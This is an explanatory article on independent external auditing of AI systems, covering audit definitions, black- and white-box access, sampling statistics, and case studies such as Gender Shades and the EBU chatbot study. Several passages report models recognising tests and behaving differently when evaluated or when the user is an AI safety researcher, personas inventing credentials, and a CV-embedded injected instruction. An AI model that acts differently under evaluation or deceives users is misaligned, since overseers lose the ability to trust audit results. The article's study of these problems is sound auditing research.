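# Independent External Auditing of AI Systems: Methods, Auditors and Funding

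## What an external audit of an AI system is

An external audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the organisation that develops it, by people who do not work for that organisation. The auditors assess what they find against a criterion fixed beforehand, which may be a law, a technical standard, a claim the company has made, or a question such as whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. The company or public body under examination is called the auditee. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, scores defendants for courts or recognises faces, as well as social media feeds and, more recently, general-purpose language models.

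AI audits take their name from two older practices. Accountants examine a company's books with the company's cooperation and give an opinion that investors rely on. Social scientists use "audit" for field experiments in which matched applicants seek the same flat or job and researchers record how each fares, usually without the landlord or employer knowing. Much of the disagreement over what counts as an AI audit seems to arise because some people have the first practice in mind and others the second.

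### The parts of an audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, then communicating the result to stakeholders. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) emphasises comparing a product's actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations. Together, these definitions give an audit a target, a criterion, evidence, an auditor and a report.

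For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, some of which score candidates' skills from CVs and written applications. The companies took part voluntarily between August 2023 and May 2024. The criterion was UK data protection law, which requires companies to process personal information fairly, collect no more than they need and tell people what they do with it. For evidence, the auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. Each company received its own report, and the ICO published a summary of the common themes in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024).

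The companies accepted 97% of the 296 recommendations in that summary in full and the rest in part. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from the application, or from the name alone, and the ICO judged such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. The ICO described its findings as a snapshot, since companies may have changed their practices afterwards.

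The ICO checked whether companies monitored their tools for bias. Its published method does not include measuring the bias itself, so an applicant could not learn from the summary whether a given tool marks down CVs with Black-sounding names. That takes a different criterion and different evidence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) supplies an example: its researchers tested fourteen language models with paired CVs, using 24,024 paired job postings per model to look for racial bias. Only one model favoured white-coded names, and the same model favoured male-coded names. But no quantity of paired CVs would reveal that a company had scraped candidates' profiles from social media without telling them, which is the sort of thing the ICO did find. (The two exercises also cover different software, since the ICO left generative AI out.)

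An audit can miss just as much through its choice of target. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe a review of more than 100 field studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. An audit of a CV screener covers only the screening stage of hiring.

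### Evaluation, red teaming, internal review and certification

Some related activities produce documents that look like audit reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations operating them, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit may include both, but it also requires a qualified party to work systematically through the evidence to assure others that information is accurate or that the auditee meets a standard. For example, running a CV-scoring model on a fixed set of test questions is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit once someone independent judges the score against a criterion and reports the judgement. The glossary of Mozilla, the internet non-profit, describes audits as evaluations "with an expectation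 for accountability".

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a structured adversarial exercise, and contrasts it with methods that aim to represent a population. Suppose a red team hides an instruction in a CV, and the AI system screening applicants ranks that candidate first. Auditors can use the result as evidence that the failure can happen, but they would need other tests to estimate how often it happens among ordinary applicants.

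In an internal review, a company's own staff examine its system. They have the best access and are well placed to get problems fixed. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, and the case became public in 2018. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, that publicity was an exception, because companies do not usually disclose what their own teams find or whether they acted on it.

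Certification is a formal declaration that a product or organisation meets a standard. It normally rests on an external audit, but many audits end without one, and the ICO's public summary gives recommendations rather than passes and fails. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues for a stricter definition, in which an effective external audit must reach a determined outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people relying on it can act. It also requires that the auditor have formal access to the system. On that view, a journalist who tests a product from outside does useful work but does not conduct an audit. The strict definition suits an investor or regulator who needs a dependable verdict, but it excludes much of the work that first brought harm from algorithms to public attention.

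On 30 May 2024 Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, corrected some people's impression that METR had audited GPT-4 and Claude. She wrote that METR had "not intended to claim to have audited anything" and that its work on those models amounted to informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform decisions about release, and METR's access was too limited for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's published account, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, tested early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

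The system METR tested differed from the product released to the public, and METR had no duty to report to the public. Calling this an audit would have misled people about what METR's silence meant. When an auditor has a duty to report, silence about serious problems is mildly reassuring. But people could infer nothing from METR's silence, because the non-disclosure agreements would have kept it silent whatever the tests had shown.

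Developers are also careful with the word "audit". The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI companies, expressly excludes broader AI auditing from its scope. Yet two of the functions it gives outside assessors come close to auditing: confirming that the developer's tests were sound, and checking safety claims by different methods. A third function is to provide extra expertise or staff during busy periods of testing, which is more like helping with the developer's work than judging it.

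### First, second and third parties

Auditors in other industries classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. Raji and colleagues describe three types. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, the other side of a contract checks that the company is keeping to the terms, as when a city tests face recognition software it is buying. In a third-party audit, an independent body engaged for the purpose does the audit, usually to standards set in advance. In its 2025 draft of *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, published in final form in 2026, the international standards organisation ISO also reserved "second party" for organisations auditing their suppliers and other outside parties.

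Writers on AI often use the same terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), for example, calls auditors "external" if the auditee hires them and "third-party" if it does not.

| Who examines the system | Raji and colleagues | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party | Internal |
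| An independent firm the developer hires | Third party | Second party | External |
| A regulator | Third party | Third party | Third party |
| A journalist with no contract | External oversight, not conventionally an audit | Third party | Third party |

In the broad sense, every row of the table except the first describes an external audit, but the differences between the rows matter, and companies have an interest in blurring them. The company pymetrics, which sells candidate-screening software, brought in the researchers Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove as contractors to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. It then marketed the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Knowing who paid the auditor and who could stop publication is more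 informative than knowing whether an audit is called first-, second- or third-party.

### Model, product and company

A CV-screening service may consist of a language model from one company inside an application from another. Mökander and colleagues therefore propose separate audits at three levels. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, including how it manages development and who is responsible for what. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before release. An application audit examines the finished product. Auditors at each level can use results from the others. For example, an application auditor can use weaknesses found in the model audit to decide what to examine.

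A dispute over face recognition shows why a finding at one level may not hold at another. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's software on members of the US Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, when the company recommended 99% for public safety uses. The ACLU answered that 80% was the default setting. Vecchione and colleagues conclude from this that auditors should test systems under actual conditions of use rather than ideal ones. An auditor who examined only the model, and not how customers set it up, would have missed the dispute over the confidence threshold.

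Auditing an AI company's products alone would miss some risks, such as harm from a model the company uses only internally or the theft of a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors of the most capable ("frontier") systems to examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. They also want each audit to carry an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the audit justifies given its access, time and depth.

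### Black-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and study the outputs. In the paired-CV test, for example, the researcher submits the same CV under two names and compares the answers.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), and train the model further. Karvonen and Marks (2025) used access to model internals to reduce hiring bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they added realistic details to the prompts, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, racial and gender differences of up to 12%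 in interview rates appeared, even with anti-bias instructions that had worked in simpler tests. They then altered the internal representations linked to race and gender, which reduced the differences to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them. Altering these representations required white-box access, though a black-box tester could have measured the original differences.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. The ICO's audits relied mainly on this kind of material. Black-box results need some caution, since a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased,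 and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs for only the tested cases.

### From housing tests to language models

In the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups in the United States worked with researchers to document discrimination, when civil rights law gave them few other tools. Vecchione and colleagues recount that by the 1970s the federal housing department was sponsoring large in-person audits with local groups, which demonstrated discrimination against Black renters and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy. The method was paired testing, in which two testers, matched in everything except race, approach the same landlord or agent, and a consistent difference in treatment counts as evidence of discrimination.

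Researchers later did much of this work with paper applications instead of live testers, which gave them tighter control and far larger samples. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with invented CVs, four to each employer, and found that applicants with Black-sounding names received markedly fewer callbacks. The method involved deceiving employers, but courts have held classic audit studies lawful, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023).

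In the 2010s researchers began applying the method to online platforms. Mökander and colleagues date AI auditing as a field to a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and co-authors, *Auditing Algorithms*. Some researchers ran sock-puppet audits, in which programs pose as users and record what a platform shows them. Others recruited real people. The news organisation The Markup, for example, had a panel install a custom browser that tracked what Facebook and YouTube served them. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica analysed the risk scores that a company sold to predict reoffending, and found that they falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. That study, among the best known, involved no experiment. Vecchione and colleagues observed that by 2021 people were calling almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit.

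General-purpose models raised questions that paired testing could not answer, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The early testing of GPT-4 was one attempt to answer them. Government bodies later began testing models too, and Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety problems before release that developers then addressed. Paired testing was also applied to general-purpose models. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that put 168,000 housing questions to GPT-4, varying race, gender and other traits, and found racial steering, which means pointing people towards different neighbourhoods according to race. A 2026 follow-up on seven models found that the steering varied substantially between cities, so a result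 from one city may not hold in another.

Evidence about external audits comes from tests of AI systems, observation of systems in everyday use, surveys of and interviews with auditors, and controlled experiments on how auditors' access affects what they can detect. It also comes from reports by investigators and embedded evaluators (outside testers who work within a company with access to its systems and staff), and from records from places where the law requires audits.

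## Testing a system by sending it inputs

Black-box access often requires only an ordinary customer account, and it is enough to measure, for instance, whether a CV screener invites men to interview more often than women. Choosing good inputs and judging how strong a conclusion the results support are harder than sending the inputs.

### A test from start to finish

Suppose an auditor suspects that a language model that screens CVs favours candidates with white-sounding names. To test this, the auditor has to decide which model to test, which jobs to include, what instructions to give and what counts as favouring someone. The question might then be whether this model, when told to invite or reject applicants for office jobs, invites a larger share of CVs with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. The auditor should fix the question before looking at any results, because someone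 who compares twenty pairs of groups, each at the usual 95% confidence level, should expect about one false alarm even if the system treats everyone alike.

Next, the auditor makes two copies of each CV, identical except for the name. If the copies also had different home addresses, the auditor could not tell whether a gap in the results came from the name or the neighbourhood. A name may also suggest an age or a social class, so it helps to use many names for each group.

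The auditor then enters each copy in a fresh conversation, so that the model's answer to one cannot affect its answer to the other. The auditor also mixes the two groups rather than running one on Monday and the other on Friday, because the company may change the model in between. Logging the date, the model version and the exact wording of every prompt helps anyone who wants to repeat the test.

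Scoring is easy if the model answers "invite" or "reject". If it writes a paragraph about each candidate, a person or a second model has to score each paragraph using written rules, and the auditor has to check that the scoring is reliable. The auditor then compares the groups' results and estimates how much chance could have affected them.

### The selection-rate gap and its sampling error

The usual comparison is the selection-rate gap, the difference between two groups in how often the system gives the favourable answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call it the demographic parity gap and define it as the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for the two groups. For a yes-or-no screener, the average prediction is simply the share of CVs it selects. (The impact ratio divides one share by the other instead.)

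Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two selection rates, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the number of CVs in each group. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If the auditor repeated the test many times with fresh CVs, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

Suppose the model selects 52% of 1,000 CVs with white-sounding names and 46% of 1,000 with Black-sounding names, a gap of 6 percentage points. The standard error is about 2.2 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be trivial or quite large.

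With only 100 CVs in each group and the same two rates, the margin of error grows to nearly 14 points and the interval runs from about -8 to 20. That result is compatible with serious discrimination against Black-sounding names, some discrimination in the other direction, or none at all, so it is not evidence that the model is fair. A vendor who ran this small test could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, which would mislead readers who did not ask about the sample size.

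The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many CVs. Measuring this gap to within 2 percentage points either way would take about 4,800 CVs per group. Goyal and colleagues found that data and computing power mattered more than deeper access to the model for estimating gaps like this one.

Matched pairs make a test more precise than the formula suggests, since the formula assumes that the two groups contain unrelated CVs. Suppose the auditor submits the same 1,000 CVs under both kinds of name. The model selects 430 under both names, 90 only under the white-sounding name and 30 only under the Black-sounding one. The rates are still 52% and 46%, but now only the 120 CVs with split decisions carry information about the gap. The margin becomes

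$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{(90+30) - (90-30)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 points, which gives an interval from 3.9 to 8.1. The gain depends on how often the model makes the same decision on both copies, which the auditor learns only by running the test.

These intervals account only for sampling error. Testing a system with a thousand CVs that look nothing like real applications would give a narrow interval, but it wouldn't show how the system treats real applications.

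### Gender Shades

Matched pairs are harder to make from faces than from CVs. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first had to build a set of faces, because the existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government set, were darker-skinned women. A product could misclassify a third of those women and lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

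Their own set held photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and that together covered a wide range of skin colours. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set. Three people labelled the faces on the six-point scale dermatologists use for skin type, and a dermatologist chose the final labels. The gender labels recorded whether each person appeared to be a man or a woman, based on their name, title and photograph.

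Buolamwini and Gebru ran the test in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the last column might have thought all three products were usable. Sampling error cannot explain the differences between groups. The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for them has a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. Microsoft's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

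But differences in the photographs might have caused the errors, since those from the European parliaments tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than those from the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose photographs were consistent and whose skin types varied most, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. They still did not conclude that skin colour was the whole cause, since it may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Separating those explanations would probably require access to the training data, which outsiders did not have.

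### The follow-up, and what it could not separate

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their paper in December 2017, with the company names removed, and the names became public in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again on the same faces for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

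The follow-up also covered two companies that *Gender Shades* had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. The pair make a poor control group for judging whether being named by an auditor leads companies to fix their products. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these faces in 2017, so how much they had improved by 2018 is unknown. Both might have been getting better just as fast as the named companies, from a worse start. Companies were also not assigned at random to be named or left out, and Kairos had responded publicly to the original study, so the study had some effect on it too. Ordinary product updates, competition and press coverage of biased algorithms could each account for part of the named companies' improvement.

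There is still decent evidence that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the largest improvements came in the group it had singled out, though that group also had the most room to improve. The audit probably hastened the fixes, but it is unknown by how much. A better design would have tested all five companies both before and after publication.

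IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside testers found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the outside testers accepted whichever label scored higher. Both figures can be correct, because the result depends on the confidence threshold, as it did in the ACLU's dispute with Amazon.

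Face analysis still had problems after one task was fixed. The US standards agency NIST later tested 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry, on a separate task: checking whether two photographs show the same person. They falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm.

According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group Buolamwini founded, IBM no longer makes face recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification from photographs. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, the large companies tested also made commitments of varying strength to stop selling face recognition to the police. These decisions followed years of campaigning as well as the audits, so it is hard to tell how much the audits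 contributed. The group has stopped distributing the original photographs because European data protection law now covers many of them. It planned to release the products' recorded outputs instead, which would let researchers reanalyse the 2017 results but not test a new product on the same faces.

### Testing chatbots

A chatbot writes prose rather than returning one of two labels, as a gender classifier does, so somebody has to read its answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest tests of this sort for its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real search queries, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Then 271 journalists rated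 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, without being told which assistant had written each one.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as citing a source that did not support the claim, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

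With about 675 answers per assistant, the formula for the selection-rate gap gives a margin of roughly 5 points on the difference between any two assistants. Gemini was clearly worse than the rest, but Copilot and ChatGPT were too close to rank. The real margins are probably wider, because the 2,709 answers all came from the same 30 questions and so were not independent. Results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different list of questions could have changed the headline figure considerably.

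The 45% figure is hard to put in context because the journalists rated only AI answers. The study does not show how often articles or summaries by people would fail the same checks. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, since assistants use their reporting and may take their readers. Hiding the assistants' names kept reviewers from favouring one company, but every reviewer still knew that a machine had written the text.

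The EBU reported that the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's results fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier round to 37% in the second. This looks like real progress, but its size is uncertain. The BBC's part of the second round had at most 120 answers to the shared questions, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points before counting any error in the first round. The organisers also had to settle the second set of questions further in advance, so it was less likely to include fast-moving stories, on which assistants do badly.

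*News Integrity in AI Assistants* relied on human readers, and the participating journalists said that one answer could take hours to check. Scoring answers with a language model is faster. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* used this method to test whether models disclose that they are AI when told to play a human professional. The study gave 16 models six roles, four professional and two for comparison, and asked four questions in each role, such as "How did you acquire your expertise?". With 50 repeats of every combination, there were 19,200 trials. A language model judged whether each answer disclosed that it came from an AI. Its judgements closely matched human labels, with a kappa of 0.908, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

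The models' behavior depended heavily on the profession they were assigned. Some described a medical school and a surgical residency they had never attended. An auditor who tested the models only without an assigned role would have missed this.

### Models that change, answers that vary

A black-box result describes the system only as it was when tested. The EBU's partners collected their answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. By the time the EBU published in October, GPT-5 had replaced it. Outsiders could see that change, but Copilot and Perplexity offered free users no choice of model, and the EBU could list only a default setting for each, without a model name. If the company behind such a product swaps the model, outsiders may notice only that the answers have shifted. Auditors can resend a fixed set of prompts at intervals, which reveals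 that something has changed but not what or why. Even this is difficult when every answer takes hours of a journalist's time.

Answers also vary when nothing has changed, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. A single answer may therefore be a fluke. The persona study repeated each combination of model, role and question 50 times, which still leaves a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points on the rate for any one combination. Repeats also don't show how a system responds to other prompts. The 19,200 trials covered only 24 combinations of role and question for each model, and another might have given quite different results. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between repeating prompts and adding new ones. New prompts are usually more useful for estimating how a system behaves in general, while repeats help more in checking whether a particular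 dangerous answer ever appears.

### Prompts unlike real use

Test prompts often differ from what real users type. In the EBU's study of how assistants handle broadcasters' journalism, the partners began each question with a request to use their own material where possible. They also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep assistants off their sites. Both steps suited the study's purpose, but ordinary users do not write such prefixes and the partners restored the blocks afterwards, so the results may not match what people normally see.

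A further problem is that recent models may recognise when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that when testers checked whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cave in to a user's political opinions, it replied, "I think you're testing me", and asked them to be honest about it. The testers called that test somewhat clumsy, but the ability is not limited to clumsy tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, in which researchers from the MATS training programme and the evaluation group Apollo Research found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

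If a model behaves better when it is being tested, a black-box audit would make it look safer than it is. Auditors can discard the runs in which the model mentions being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Writing about its own audits, Anthropic suggested asking of any alarming transcript whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit.

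### When the answer depends on who is asking

*User Awareness in Frontier Models*, written for the non-profit AI lab Transluce by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues in August 2026, describes an experiment on a related problem. The researchers gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The identity appeared where Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, would normally supply it, such as in the account's email address. The tasks had nothing to do with the user. In one, the model chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way in reality.

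When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, the model's stated confidence that it would follow through was 1.4 percentage points lower on average. It also rated its chances on hard problems 1.5 points lower and marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These shifts were small but too consistent to be chance, and they were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in following through fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious.

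Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Some older models referred to the user's identity in their written reasoning (Claude Opus 4.5 did so 30% of the time). The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3% of cases, but their behaviour still shifted. An auditor who reads the reasoning for signs of special treatment would therefore usually find none.

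How much this matters depends on the audit. In a paired CV test, the same account submits both copies, so an effect that applies equally to both cancels out of the gap. A test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests has no such comparison, so the effect can distort its result. The largest shifts also tended to occur for AI safety researchers, who are likely to run safety tests from their own accounts. Auditors can avoid this by inventing a test user, but then they won't see how the model treats real people it recognises.

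Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field does not really know how to solve this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued in the same article that auditors should not trust test environments alone and need to sample what a model does when nothing suggests it is being watched. Steinhardt was unconvinced by having people review random samples of real conversations, because that does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

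## Watching systems in use: scraping, donated data and public records

Auditors who worry that a system can detect that it is being tested, or that their prompts are unlike real ones, can study the system in everyday use. They can scrape its pages, run artificial accounts on a platform, ask real users to share what they saw, or request records from a public body that uses the software. The results are closer to what people experience, but auditors usually have less control over the system's inputs, which makes it harder to tell why the system behaved as it did.

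### Scraping

Scraping means using a program to collect web pages that a person could open by hand. The auditor lists the pages and writes a program that requests each one and saves a dated copy. The auditor then extracts the relevant details and checks a sample against the originals.

For its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from a court clerk's website in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters matched these records to defendants by name and date of birth. Clerks had mistyped some of those details, so some defendants ended up with the wrong criminal history. In a random sample of 400 cases, 15 matches (3.75%) were wrong. An error rate of that size does little harm if the errors fall evenly on everyone, but it could distort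 a comparison between racial groups if clerks mistyped one group's names more often. Fifteen wrong matches are too few to tell whether they did.

A social media feed is harder to scrape than a court website because each account gets a different feed, depending on what it has done before. *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, a 2026 study, used one TikTok account and one Instagram account, with pauses of 1 to 10 seconds between actions to imitate a person scrolling. Political posts made up about 9.7% of the TikTok feed and 41% of the Instagram feed. These figures don't show which platform is more political, because the TikTok account followed German parties and political media in early 2025, while the Instagram account followed American politicians and media in the months before the 2024 election. The scraping program also liked posts it had flagged, which probably changed which posts came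 next.

### Sock-puppet accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor opens new accounts and controls what they do. The auditor gives each account a history, for instance by having it watch one party's videos, checks that the platform has picked up on that history, and then records what the platform recommends. As with paired CVs, the accounts should differ only in the characteristic being tested.

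Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, opened 21 TikTok accounts a week for 27 weeks, using false locations in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each week, nine accounts spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic-aligned videos, nine did the same with Republican-aligned videos, and three skipped this stage. For the next six days, every account watched whatever TikTok recommended, pausing for an hour after every ten videos to avoid bot detection. The researchers then used three language models to classify the videos by vote, based on English transcripts, as political or not and by which side they took. Only 23% of the distinct videos had such transcripts, but the partisan mix in a large sample of the other videos was similar.

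Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content matching their party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts saw roughly 8% more content from the opposing side. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking a party rather than praising one. Likes, views, shares, comments and follower counts did not explain the imbalance. But outsiders cannot see everything TikTok measures, such as how long real users watch a video, so the algorithm may have been responding to audience behaviour that the auditors could not check.

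The analysis included only 323 of the 567 accounts. TikTok shut some down, others lost their internet connection, and Ibrahim and colleagues dropped pairs that had watched too few videos. They compared Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week over equal numbers of videos, which should remove much of the bias from these losses. They had planned to continue past the presidential inauguration in January 2025 but had to stop when TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November, so a platform can end this kind of audit without intending to.

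Artificial accounts may also fail to trigger the personalisation that an audit is meant to study. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan election videos was not enough to make TikTok personalise the accounts' feeds politically, so the researchers added active searches when training their 25 accounts. If an audit finds no difference between its accounts, the platform may be fair, or the accounts' activity may not have been enough to signal the intended user profiles. This makes it important to check the accounts' feeds before the main test.

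Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make their accounts more lifelike by having a language model control them. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types. For each post on X, the model decided in character whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The abstract gives 1,120 accounts, but the appendix counts 826 as deployed. Over the 24 days from election day 2024, the accounts encountered more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

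The design also separates what users do from who they appear to be. Let $\pi$ be a persona's behaviour, $s_0$ and $s_1$ two versions of its profile (aged 25 and 55, say), and $Y$ some property of the resulting feed, such as the share of toxic posts. Write $\bar{Y}_\pi(s)$ for the average of $Y$ across accounts that combine behaviour $\pi$ with profile $s$. The effect of changing the profile is then

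$$\bar{Y}_\pi(s_1)-\bar{Y}_\pi(s_0)$$

Comparing real 25-year-olds with 55-year-olds could not isolate this effect, because the two groups also behave differently. Changing the age, gender or location made little difference on average across all the personas. Within individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would produce. X therefore probably responds to these details, in different directions for different users, but around half of the significant effects may be due to chance.

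Mistakes in the language model's portrayal of, say, a conservative retiree affect both versions of the profile equally, so they should not create a false gap between the two. They could still distort comparisons between conservative and progressive personas. Synthetic users also can't show how many real people receive a given kind of feed.

### Data donation

Auditors need real users for that. In a data donation study, the auditor typically builds a browser extension, tells volunteers what it will collect, and pools the records they agree to send.

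Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes one of the largest such studies. Mozilla released RegretsReporter, an extension that let volunteers fill in a short form to report a YouTube video they wished they had not watched. With the volunteer's permission, the extension also sent up to five YouTube pages that had led to the video. It counted how many videos each volunteer watched without recording which ones, so that Mozilla could calculate rates as well as totals. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them filed reports, for a total of 3,362.

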